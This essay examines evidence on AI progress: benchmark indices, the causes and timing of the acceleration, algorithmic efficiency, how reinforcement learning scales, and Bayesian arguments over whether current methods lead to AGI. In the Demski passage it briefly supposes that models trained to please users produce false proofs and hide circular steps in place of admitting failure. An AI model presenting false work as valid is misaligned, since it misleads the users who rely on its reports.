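To tell whether such changes sped up progress overall, researchers need a scale on which they can place models from different years. Single benchmarks don't last long enough. Early models all score close to zero on a hard test, and a few years later the best models all score close to 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that DeepMind paid for, join many benchmarks together with one formula:

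score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If a is 1, a model scores 73 per cent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 per cent when it is two units above, and 2 per cent when it is four units below.

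A fitting program looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models scored on different benchmarks can still be compared, because the results of models scored on both show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. The formula determines only relative positions, so someone has to choose values for two points to set the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the version that Epoch AI keeps up to date, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

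The fitting program isn't given models' release dates or compute use, so any trend over time comes from the scores. But the method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models did better than their capability number predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that ran different models in different harnesses, so a rise in the index can reflect a better harness as well as a better model.

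### Why the date of the speed-up doesn't settle its cause

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the highest index score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. Two joined straight lines fit these scores better than one. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast. This estimate is based on only 17 record-setting models. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date it began.

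It is tempting to credit reasoning models, but even the latest date in that range comes before the release of o1-preview in September 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same difficulty about a different measure. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. According to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, time horizons began to grow faster in February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend. (Epoch AI dates the change in METR's measure to October 2024.)

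Part of the mismatch may come from Epoch AI's method, which required the two lines to meet. A fit of that kind tends to put the bend too early if scores jumped. A later Epoch AI analysis, using data from September 2026, fits separate lines to the best reasoning models and the best non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6, and the reasoning line was already almost five points higher when the first reasoning models appeared. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it crosses the other in about February 2024, seven months before anybody could use a reasoning model. A jump in September 2024 could therefore look like a bend that spring.

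Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by fitting each to earlier models' results and checking how well it predicts later ones. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, though several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. Even if progress did speed up when reasoning models arrived, developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and long written reasoning within the same few months, so the timing does not show how much each contributed.

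The kinds of tasks on which progress accelerated are better evidence of the cause than the date is. All three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. We would expect this pattern if the new training caused the speed-up, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results and could easily have missed a change.

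Comparing individual models helps more. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and the compute figures are outside estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is GPT-4's multiplied by ten.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 140 |
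| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10^26 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's pretrained network in reasoning. This added about 18 per cent to the compute and almost seven points to the score, which is more than a year's progress for non-reasoning models. Both models use the same pretrained network, so size cannot explain the gain. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the longer answers that it made possible. R1 also scored about as high as GPT-4.5 with roughly a fiftieth of the training compute. V3 is not a reasoning model, but it beat GPT-4 by seven points with a sixth of the compute, so developers had evidently become much better at ordinary training as well.

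### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Researchers measure that second kind of improvement as algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, divides recent growth in "effective compute" into three factors. Each year, compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on chips by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by roughly 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10.

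On a multiplicative scale, where two doublings count for twice as much as one, algorithms account for about 45 per cent of this growth. But estimates of algorithmic progress differ a great deal. Genewein and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a rate of about 6 times a year, which would raise the share to 58 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues arrive at 2.1 times a year for 2012 to 2023, which would lower it to 36 per cent. (The estimates cover different periods and kinds of performance, so this range is only a rough guide.)

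Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Other researchers had already suggested that this might be about ten times too high. Gundlach's team took a small modern network, replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their benefits also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement over the older kind of network, less than the 21.7-fold improvement calculated by multiplying the separate gains.

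Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one step at a time. Nearly all LLMs since then have been Transformers, which can relate all parts of a passage to one another at once. The team found that this switch produced the largest gain, and that the gain grows with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times the compute of a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann's team recommended in 2022 cut it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the improvement Gundlach's team could reconstruct, again on a multiplicative scale.

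The contributions of compute and algorithms are therefore not separate. A developer with a small budget in 2023 gained much less from the Transformer than OpenAI did, and an idea that looks mediocre in a small experiment may be very valuable in a large run. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. If a company trains the same kind of modern network every year with a growing budget and invents nothing, its efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

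These results favour the 2020 method in one respect, because if Gundlach and colleagues are right, pretraining up to 2023 needed no later invention as important as the Transformer. The Transformer was already three years old when OpenAI built GPT-3, and the 2022 correction changed the ratio of model size to training data, not the kind of network. But Gundlach and colleagues also infer that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures. Genewein and colleagues disagree that a few changes matter most, and attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small improvements.

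The evidence doesn't settle this disagreement. Gundlach's networks had at most 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 is sensitive to small errors in the slopes that the team extrapolated. The quality of training text may explain part of the gap between the team's total of 3,360 and the earlier figure of 22,000, but the team ran no experiments on it. The team also considered no innovations from after 2023, so its figures leave out reasoning models.

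### How far can reinforcement learning go?

If reinforcement learning has replaced pretraining as the main source of progress, further progress depends heavily on how well reinforcement learning scales. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued that it scales surprisingly badly.

Ord began with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show o1's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The score rises with inference compute in one chart and with reinforcement learning compute in the other. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell from the spacing that each chart covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, the score rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent with more inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with more reinforcement learning.

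The second slope is about half as steep, so the same improvement needs twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 supports this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26 to 88 per cent. The estimate is a rule of thumb, since a straight line through the first pair of scores gives about 4,000, and one through the later chart's pair gives about 7,000.

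Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier studies suggested that 100 times more pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, matching one GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. One reason it needs so much more is that pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, while a long attempt at a problem may only show whether the answer was right or wrong.

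Companies could still improve their models cheaply at first because they were spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, or by about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, as a chart from xAI suggested they did for its model Grok 4, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over. He expected more of the remaining progress to come from letting models think for longer, which makes each use more expensive. In an early reasoning model he examined, most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times longer, and a smaller part from better answers with the same amount of reasoning.

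Some readers replied that pretraining had not lost its value, so developers could go back to enlarging it. GPT-4.5's performance supports them. A month before Ord's analysis, Epoch AI had judged reinforcement learning more favourably than Ord did, estimating that tripling the training after pretraining was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. On Ord's figures, it would take about 27 times more reinforcement learning to match a tripling of pretraining. Neither estimate has much data behind it, and Epoch AI's covers the period when the methods were new and the first gains were easiest to get. Ord and Epoch AI agree that reinforcement learning couldn't keep growing so rapidly. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, companies could increase it tenfold every four months, which would soon make it the largest item in the budget.

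Longer answers have also been getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues report estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or even 13, though competition between companies explains part of this. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a chain of reasoning 30 times longer costs no more after about two years than the short one did at the start.

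Scores have since kept rising without the slowdown that Ord's argument might suggest. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 points for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, in line with the existing trend. This counts against an early end to progress, but it doesn't show that Ord was wrong about reinforcement learning. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they spend on each stage, and the index would rise in the same way if the gains came instead from longer reasoning, better harnesses or more efficient methods. A fair test of his slope would compare models that differ only in their reinforcement learning and write answers of the same length.

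### One principle or a revised route?

People who see continuity in this history say that developers have repeatedly found a process that improves with compute and then given it more, first with pretraining, then with reinforcement learning, then with inference. Each time, scores rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the resources, and the best index scores have stayed close to a straight line since the first reasoning models. Sam Altman's logarithmic rule expresses this view, and it includes the resources used to run a model as well as those used to train it.

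Others think developers had to keep revising the route. Within two years, researchers had overturned the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between parameters and text. The corrected advice did not cover reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which then produced larger gains for the money than a bigger pretraining run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. This suggests that OpenAI was still searching, because a company following a fully known route would need fewer experiments, though some experiments only tune settings for a larger run.

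GPT-4.5 is the closest test of what the 2020 method would have achieved without the additions. It scored about 11 points more than GPT-4 with ten times the pretraining compute, and some of those points must have come from two years of better training methods. If every further tenfold increase added another 11 points, a model without reasoning would have needed about 12 times GPT-4.5's compute to match GPT-5, and about 150 times to match Claude Fable 5. Matching Fable 5 would therefore have taken about 3 × 10^28 operations, more than a thousand times what GPT-4 used. The trend may not hold that far, and there may not be enough text to train such a model. The 2020 method could still have been sufficient in principle, but by 2026 developers had reached these scores with methods that its scaling laws did not describe.

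The principle of continuity has held up better than the 2020 method because it doesn't specify which process to scale, so each new method confirms it after the fact. A developer in 2023 could not have used it to decide whether to spend the next hundred million dollars on a larger network or on mathematics problems with an answer key. It also doesn't guarantee that there will be another process to scale when the present ones become too expensive. People who expect developers to find one are relying on developers' record of invention, which is a different argument from saying the recipe is already complete.

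## How far should steady gains raise confidence in one route?

Developers have kept language models improving for six years by one method after another, and many people take that record as a sign that the industry is on the right road to AGI. How good a sign it is depends on how likely the same record would have been if the road led somewhere else. Written out in full, the usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

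1. Since 2020, as developers supplied more computing power, data and training, LLMs have succeeded at more and harder tasks every year.
2. These gains will probably continue.
3. AGI is a system that succeeds at roughly the full range of intellectual tasks.
4. Therefore the current recipe, carried further, will produce AGI.

Someone could accept the premises and reject the conclusion, because the premises don't include the claim that the remaining tasks are like the ones LLMs have already learned. A student who memorises thirty Russian words a day will know most of a dictionary within a few years and may still be unable to follow a conversation. The blog post *trust me bro just one more rl scale*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly limits its extrapolation to self-contained tasks that are easy to check. It also allows that the trend may level off or steepen.

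In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, the writer Tsvi (who signs essays as TsviBT) points out the same gap. Tsvi had often asked people who expect AGI soon to spell out their reasoning, mostly without success, and so reconstructed it. The reconstructed argument is that AI systems now perform many new tasks, and although they may still do much worse on truly novel ones, current research will soon bring success there too, because the list of tasks has kept growing.

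Tsvi could think of three assumptions that might justify the last step. The first is that the tasks LLMs master have been getting steadily more creative. The second is that LLMs are already fully creative. The third is that they don't need to be, because they can help human researchers find whatever is missing. Under the third assumption, the recipe may be incomplete but should be completed soon. The first two are about the recipe itself, and they support the conclusion only if an inadequate recipe would probably not have produced the same improvement in LLMs.

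### Three hypotheses and one good year

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this unstated premise exact. Consider three hypotheses:

- R: the current recipe suffices, so that more computing power, data and practice would produce AGI at a scale people can attain.
- K: the recipe needs modest changes, of about the size of adding reinforcement learning on checkable problems.
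- M: the recipe lacks a major idea that nobody has had yet.

This works only if the definition of "the recipe" is fixed at a particular date. Someone who meant pretraining by "the recipe" in 2023 has to count the reasoning models of 2024 as a change to it, and can't later credit R with their success.

Applying the rule means multiplying the probability you gave each hypothesis beforehand by how probable that hypothesis made the observation, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. You can update the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under the first than under the second.

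The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose you give R a 20 per cent chance of being true, and K and M 40 per cent each. LLMs then have another year of gains on short tasks that a program can check. If R is true, the probability of such a year is very high, say 90 per cent, though a shortage of chips or money could prevent it. If K is true, the probability might be 85 per cent. If M is true, it is perhaps 70 per cent, because developers can keep buying computers and writing practice problems, and short checkable tasks may not need the missing idea.

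After the good year, R rises from 20 to 22.5 per cent and K from 40 to 42.5, while M falls from 40 to 35. The year supports R only slightly more than K and is only weak evidence against M, so it should hardly change your opinion.

Now suppose you see a result whose probability depends on which hypothesis is true. An LLM solves an important problem that requires a new concept, without worked examples and with nobody to grade its attempts. Suppose the probability of this is 60 per cent under R, 50 per cent under K and only 10 per cent under M. Your probabilities for R, K and M then become about 35, 56 and 9 per cent. People who started with different probabilities would respond as follows.

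| Starting view (R, K, M, per cent) | After a year of gains | After the new concept as well |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided: 20, 40, 40 | 22.5, 42.5, 35 | 35, 56, 9 |
| Optimist: 50, 40, 10 | 52, 40, 8 | 60, 38, 2 |
| Sceptic: 5, 25, 70 | 6, 28, 66 | 15, 58, 27 |

An optimist and a sceptic can see the same year of progress, reason correctly about it, and still disagree almost as much as they did before. After the new concept appears, the sceptic no longer thinks a major idea is probably missing.

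The unstated premise is therefore that steady gains are improbable if M is true. If you thought a recipe with a major gap had only a 20 per cent chance of another good year, that year would cut M from 40 per cent to 13. Some people held a similar view. In 2016 Demski gave even odds that deep learning (the use of large neural networks) was the right approach to AGI, and expected that machines able to converse as well as LLMs do would have much more real understanding. LLMs therefore came as a surprise, and Demski was right to change position when they appeared. But once you have seen fluent machines that still lack something, another year of similar progress is no longer surprising.

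Steady gains help even less in choosing between R and K, although R is what people usually mean when they say that the path is known and only has to be followed. With these numbers, a good year multiplies the odds of R against K by only 1.06, so doubling the odds would take about twelve good years.

In Tsvi's dialogue, Demski expects AGI soon without relying on R. Demski began the dialogue giving roughly even odds of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and ended it closer to 30 per cent by 2030. But if the only change over the next five years were that training runs grew 568 times larger, Demski would have given superintelligence by 2030 no more than a 10 per cent chance. Most of Demski's confidence came from expecting companies to change the recipe, with LLMs helping to find the changes.

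### Why five good years count for less than five

One good year multiplies the odds of R against M by 90/70, or about 1.3, and five such years would multiply them by about 3.5. Starting from the undecided position, five good years would raise R to 33 per cent and lower M to 19 per cent. This is a substantial change, but K would still be the most likely at 49 per cent.

But the multiplication is valid only if the years are independent given M, meaning that if M is true, one good year doesn't change the probability of the next. They probably aren't, because M covers several quite different situations. The missing idea may matter for short tasks too, in which case progress on them is about to stall. Or short tasks may never have needed the idea, in which case progress on them can continue for as long as someone pays for it.

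Suppose each version is equally likely, and a good year has a 50 per cent chance under the first and 90 per cent under the second. The average is 70 per cent, as before. After five good years, though, the second version has a 95 per cent chance of being the right one if M is true, and it gives a good year the same probability as R does. The odds of R against M have then grown by a factor of 1.9, compared with 3.5 under the simple multiplication. They can never more than double, however many good years follow. A long run of gains is therefore strong evidence against the sceptics who predicted a plateau, but not against those who didn't.

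The gains in different years also share causes. The same few companies spent rapidly growing sums on chips, trained on much the same stock of human writing, and chose tests on which their methods worked. Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam, to explain why a person might worry now, after years of exponential growth, that the water would soon reach the top. Tsvi replied that a second dam upstream had just opened fully, so the recent rise came from water that had been waiting there. The upstream water stands for existing human knowledge, which LLMs have been absorbing. Developers can get the gains from absorbing it only once.

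Demski doubted that the gains from absorbing existing human knowledge were over. Even an LLM that only absorbed and combined what people already know might start another period of rapid progress, by letting researchers put every good idea in the AI literature into a single program. That could be true, but it is a prediction about what happens after the present source of growth runs low, and the gains so far are not much evidence for it.

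Tsvi also compares the argument to extrapolating from the number of horses pulling a carriage. Somebody sees the number double from one to two to four to eight and concludes that horses will soon be able to tow a skyscraper. People later built far more powerful vehicles, but they needed several new technologies. It was sound to predict that vehicles would keep getting more powerful, but not that horses would supply the power.

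A bad year would be stronger evidence than a good one. On the illustrative numbers, a year without gains has a probability of 10 per cent under R and 30 per cent under M, so it would triple the odds of M against R. Offsetting that would take five good years. But the cause of a bad year would matter. Demski expects spending on computing power to stop growing at its recent rate by about 2030 because it will have become too large. If progress slowed at the same time, supporters of R could reasonably say that nobody was scaling the recipe any further. Demski would still count the lack of anything extraordinary by then as some evidence against the approach.

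### An argument about reasoning models

People can agree about every test result and still disagree about R, because they would expect to see different things if M were true. A short exchange on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, is an example. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an essay about people who want to slow AI down, claims that there is no good argument for when anyone might build AGI. In the forum's thread on the essay, one commenter agreed that the case for an early date was "essentially vibes-based", and others took up the point.

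One commenter thought OpenAI's o1 and o3 were blatant evidence that, by simple rules of thumb, "earth now knows how to make a science and engineering superintelligence". The method was to scale up reasoning models in something like self-play, in which a program improves by learning from its own attempts. Another commenter answered that o1, o3 and DeepSeek's R1 did show that this method can reach superhuman performance, but only on short tasks that need at most a shallow new idea and have answers a program can check easily and objectively. This commenter thought it much less clear that the method would extend to all of science and engineering.

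The reply accepts the results but disputes how strongly they suggest that no major idea is missing. If one were missing, we might still expect reinforcement learning to produce excellent solvers of contest problems, since these problems come with answers and have solutions that somebody found in an afternoon. The reply is also better than general doubt because its author says what would be stronger evidence, namely success on a long project that had no answer key and depended on a deep new concept.

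The first commenter could fairly reply that much of engineering consists of pieces somebody can check, such as whether a program runs or a bridge design stays within its stress limits, and that a system superhuman at all the pieces might be superhuman at the whole. Whether it would be depends on how much of the difficulty lies in choosing the pieces, and we can't learn that from further success on separate pieces.

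The same commenter offered a bet on the next five years. Another participant, who didn't care for formal bets, asked instead for the most impressive things the commenter was confident of seeing in that time. This is sensible because it makes both sides say what they expect before they know the result. A third commenter thought there would probably be at least one more paradigm shift before the end, but that this wasn't certain enough to justify dismissing simple scaling. That commenter leaned towards K or M and kept some probability for R.

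### Does fluent work show understanding?

People may overrate such successes partly because they judge machines by a rule that works for people. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we infer that she understands the objects she is describing, would recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, and could work out what would change if it lost one of its properties. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi argues that this inference fails for LLMs. Their training favours short, easily scored tasks with many examples, and LLMs can do well on these without whatever produces understanding in a person.

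The rule works for people because very few of them could produce pages of correct, relevant mathematics in any other way. Say that a person who understands the subject has a 90 per cent chance of talking fluently about it, and one who doesn't has a 2 per cent chance. If you begin with even odds, hearing her talk should make you 98 per cent confident that she understands. An LLM that has read every textbook might have a 50 per cent chance of talking fluently without understanding. The same performance should then raise your confidence only to 64 per cent. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

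Fluent output is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in an LLM than in a person, but it is still evidence. Tsvi's point removes a reason for believing that LLMs understand, but evidence that they don't has to come from observing their failures.

Demski reports some failures of this kind. An LLM could discuss category theory like an interactive textbook, with no flaw that Demski could find in its explanations, but it made basic mistakes as soon as a question departed from the usual examples. When it tried to prove new theorems, its proofs usually hid a step that assumed the conclusion, and in newer versions such steps were only harder to find. However, Demski had not repeated the category theory discussion with a reasoning model, so that example describes systems that were already becoming outdated in 2025. Another possible cause of the bad proofs is that developers train LLMs to give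 users what they ask for, which may lead a model to produce a false proof instead of saying that it couldn't find a valid one.

Researchers can detect memorisation in an LLM the way teachers detect it in students, by changing the question, and they can also look inside the network. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, a philosophy of science manuscript by Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), cites work on a language model that played the board game Othello. The model had formed an internal representation of the board, which influenced its moves. In that case at least, prediction had produced something like a model of the game. Tsvi's broken inference is therefore a good reason to check each ability separately rather than assume the result.

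Scores on tests designed for people need the same caution. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, commentators gave GPT-4 an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. IQ tests are informative about people because people who do well on one kind of reasoning task tend to do well on others. The models' results lacked the correlations that would show the test measured the same thing in them, so their IQ scores meant very little.

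### Was the task easier than it looked?

When an LLM does something that seemed to need general intelligence, people usually conclude that it has more general intelligence than they thought. Tsvi accepts this but says they should also conclude that the task needs less general intelligence than they thought. Tsvi calls this second revision the missing update. For example, many people once believed that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess at the highest level. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through an enormous number of possible moves.

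When a machine succeeds at a task, we should raise both our estimate that it is generally intelligent and our estimate that the task didn't need general intelligence. Suppose the first has a 5 per cent chance of being true, the second independently has a 10 per cent chance, and the machine succeeds if either is true and otherwise fails. After a success, the chance that the machine is generally intelligent rises to 34 per cent, and the chance that the task didn't need general intelligence rises to 69 per cent. Someone who makes only the first revision will greatly overestimate the machine.

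Somebody could misuse the second revision to dismiss any result by claiming that the task had never needed intelligence. Demski makes a similar complaint about "god-of-the-gaps" reasoning, named after the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. People who define creativity as whatever LLMs still lack can keep narrowing the definition as LLMs improve, until it covers nothing.

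How much a second success should raise confidence depends on whether the tasks are related. Suppose the machine succeeds at another task that also had a 10 per cent chance of not needing general intelligence. If the two tasks are unrelated, there was only a 1 per cent chance at the outset that neither needed it, and the probability that the machine is generally intelligent rises from 34 to 84 per cent. If whatever would let a machine do the first task without general intelligence would also let it do the second, the second success adds nothing and the probability stays at 34 per cent.

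A critic can therefore reasonably decline to become more confident in scaling as long as one explanation covers all its successes. A critic who has to invent a new reason for each success has lost the argument. Tsvi's explanation is that the successes are all on short, scorable tasks with plenty of examples. This covers a great deal, but it also rules out success on other kinds of tasks, so each success of that kind makes the explanation harder to maintain.

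Tsvi predicted that, in the next few years, LLMs would probably not do insightful science by themselves, or come up by themselves with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. They would also probably not train on 300 times less data and still match the LLMs of the day, though on reflection Tsvi thought the figure should have been 1,000 or 3,000. These predictions protect the argument from Demski's complaint because they commit Tsvi to changing position if LLMs do these things.

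Tsvi is less keen on benchmarks, because a good benchmark almost has to consist of short, similar tasks with clear answers, and those tasks provide the least evidence about general intelligence. The objection is reasonable, but it means that evidence both sides could accept will be rare and will require judgment. Two mathematicians, for example, may well disagree about whether a concept is interesting.

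The missing update also favours the optimists in one respect. If one task after another turns out to need less general intelligence than people thought, the same may be true of most paid work. A system could then meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI without being AGI in Tsvi's sense. Demski drew a related lesson from the surprise of LLMs, that AI advances more by small steps and scale than by once-a-century insights. Someone who uses the missing update to defend M under Tsvi's definition should therefore give R and K more credit under the economic one.

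### Which scaling hypothesis can anyone test?

Supporters of scaling also need a hypothesis definite enough for evidence to count for or against it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on unseen text falls as a power law of the computing power used in training. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls.

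They call the weak hypothesis testable because it would be refuted if developers trained a much larger model and its loss did not fall as the power law predicts. They also call the hypothesis "empirically uninteresting", since nobody would care about the loss if it were unrelated to what models can do.

The strong hypothesis is the one people care about, but it includes no prediction of which abilities will emerge or at what scale. Supporters can count it as a success if a larger model can suddenly write a good legal brief, and say that the ability needs a still larger model if it can't. If they make unpredictability part of the definition, no result can prove them wrong, so they lose most of the credit for being right. In Bayesian terms, the strong hypothesis assigns no particular probability to a given ability appearing next year, so we can't calculate how much seeing that ability should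 raise our confidence.

Supporters have a theory of why abilities should appear, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. To predict text it has never seen, a model has to find a compact summary of the regularities in its training data rather than just store the data, and the best summary may be a simulation of whatever produced the text. Sutskever has similarly argued that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality behind it. The Othello result fits this idea. But we can't use the compression hypothesis to predict which parts of reality a model will simulate at a given loss, so it does not yet make the strong hypothesis testable.

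Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object to the strong hypothesis "in its current guise", and its supporters could repair it by registering, in advance, predictions that name an ability, a test and an amount of computing power, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's programming exercises. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend this, together with a theory of why the ability should appear at that scale. They also doubt that human abilities are the right ones to look for. Psychologists can design sensible tests of how apes understand one another because they know how cooperation and competition helped apes' ancestors, but nobody has a comparable account of what an LLM's intelligence is for.

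That last doubt matters less for AGI than for psychology. If a system runs a payroll department well for a year, an employer doesn't need a theory of its mind to know it can do the job. But somebody who wants to predict from today's tests what a model ten times larger will do does need such a theory.

Like the strong hypothesis, R is hard to refute because its supporters can always say that the attainable scale is a little larger than anything tried so far. They can make it testable by naming a budget and a date. K has the same problem, since almost any change looks modest once somebody has made it. So does M if its supporters never say what the missing idea would allow a machine to do.

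### Does the lack of a rival count in favour?

Another argument for the current recipe doesn't depend on its results. Many clever people want to build AGI, and no other method has come close to what LLMs can do, perhaps because no other method would work.

The philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger made this kind of reasoning precise in their paper "The No Alternatives Argument". They had scientific theories in mind, especially ones like string theory in physics that are very hard to test directly. Nobody knows how many satisfactory alternatives to a theory exist. If there are few, the theory is more likely to be right, and scientists are also more likely to search for alternatives without finding any. A failed search is therefore evidence that there are few alternatives, and hence that the theory is right. The philosophers proved that this holds under fairly mild assumptions.

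They did not prove that the increase is large. Scientists may also fail to find alternatives because the problem is too hard for them, and the more likely that is, the weaker their failure is as evidence. Its strength also depends on how hard they looked. If you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a method has no good alternatives, and a thorough search that would miss them 30 per cent of the time finds none, your confidence that there are none should rise to 77 per cent. If hardly anyone has looked, so that alternatives would be missed 95 per cent of the time, it should rise only to 51 per cent.

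AI research in recent years is closer to the second case than its size suggests. Companies have put most of their money into LLMs. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* observes that many of the new researchers think alike and work on scaling up, applying or varying existing ideas. A rival method would also need a lot of money before anyone could compare it fairly. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so an equally good idea could be producing unremarkable results in a university lab now.

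In the dialogue with Tsvi, Demski doubts that the choice of method matters so much. Demski suggests that genetic algorithms do about as well as deep learning when people put similar ingenuity and computing power into them, and that the same is true of recurrent networks (which include LSTMs) and Transformers. If so, there are many rival methods and the argument from their absence rests on a false premise, but AGI would be easier to find because many routes would work. The large efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer is evidence against Demski's claim about recurrent networks, at least for language models at large scale.

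The argument also works less well for methods than for theories. A physicist who has eliminated every rival to a theory can often assume that some theory is true, but an engineer can't assume that any method now available will work. Evolution produced people, so we know that some process can produce general intelligence, but perhaps nobody has yet thought of one that developers could afford to run. If M is true, the decisive idea is one that nobody has had, so we should expect to see no successful rival. If R is true, other methods might also be sufficient, and somebody might have found one. The absence of a rival is therefore no reason to prefer R to M, and may even favour M slightly.

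Steady gains can still be a good reason to invest in LLMs. A company with ten billion dollars to spend this year has to spend it on methods that exist, and scaling LLMs has by far the best results. Its directors can believe that scaling is the best investment available and that it will probably fall short of AGI.

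## When does early success predict eventual success?

AI researchers have often made a strong start on a problem and then stopped well short of solving it. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher who organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952, saw this happen in his own field. He called the mistake behind it the fallacy of the first step, which is to assume that when a computer does something badly that no computer could do before, it will do it well with time and more engineering. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he thought the distance from not doing something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it well.

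Early translation programs relied on dictionaries and some grammar. Bar-Hillel's example of a sentence they couldn't handle was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box (Asia Times, 2020). A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but neither the dictionary nor the grammar includes this fact about sizes. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) argued that a program would need something like a universal encyclopaedia, and dismissed the idea of giving it one as a fantasy.

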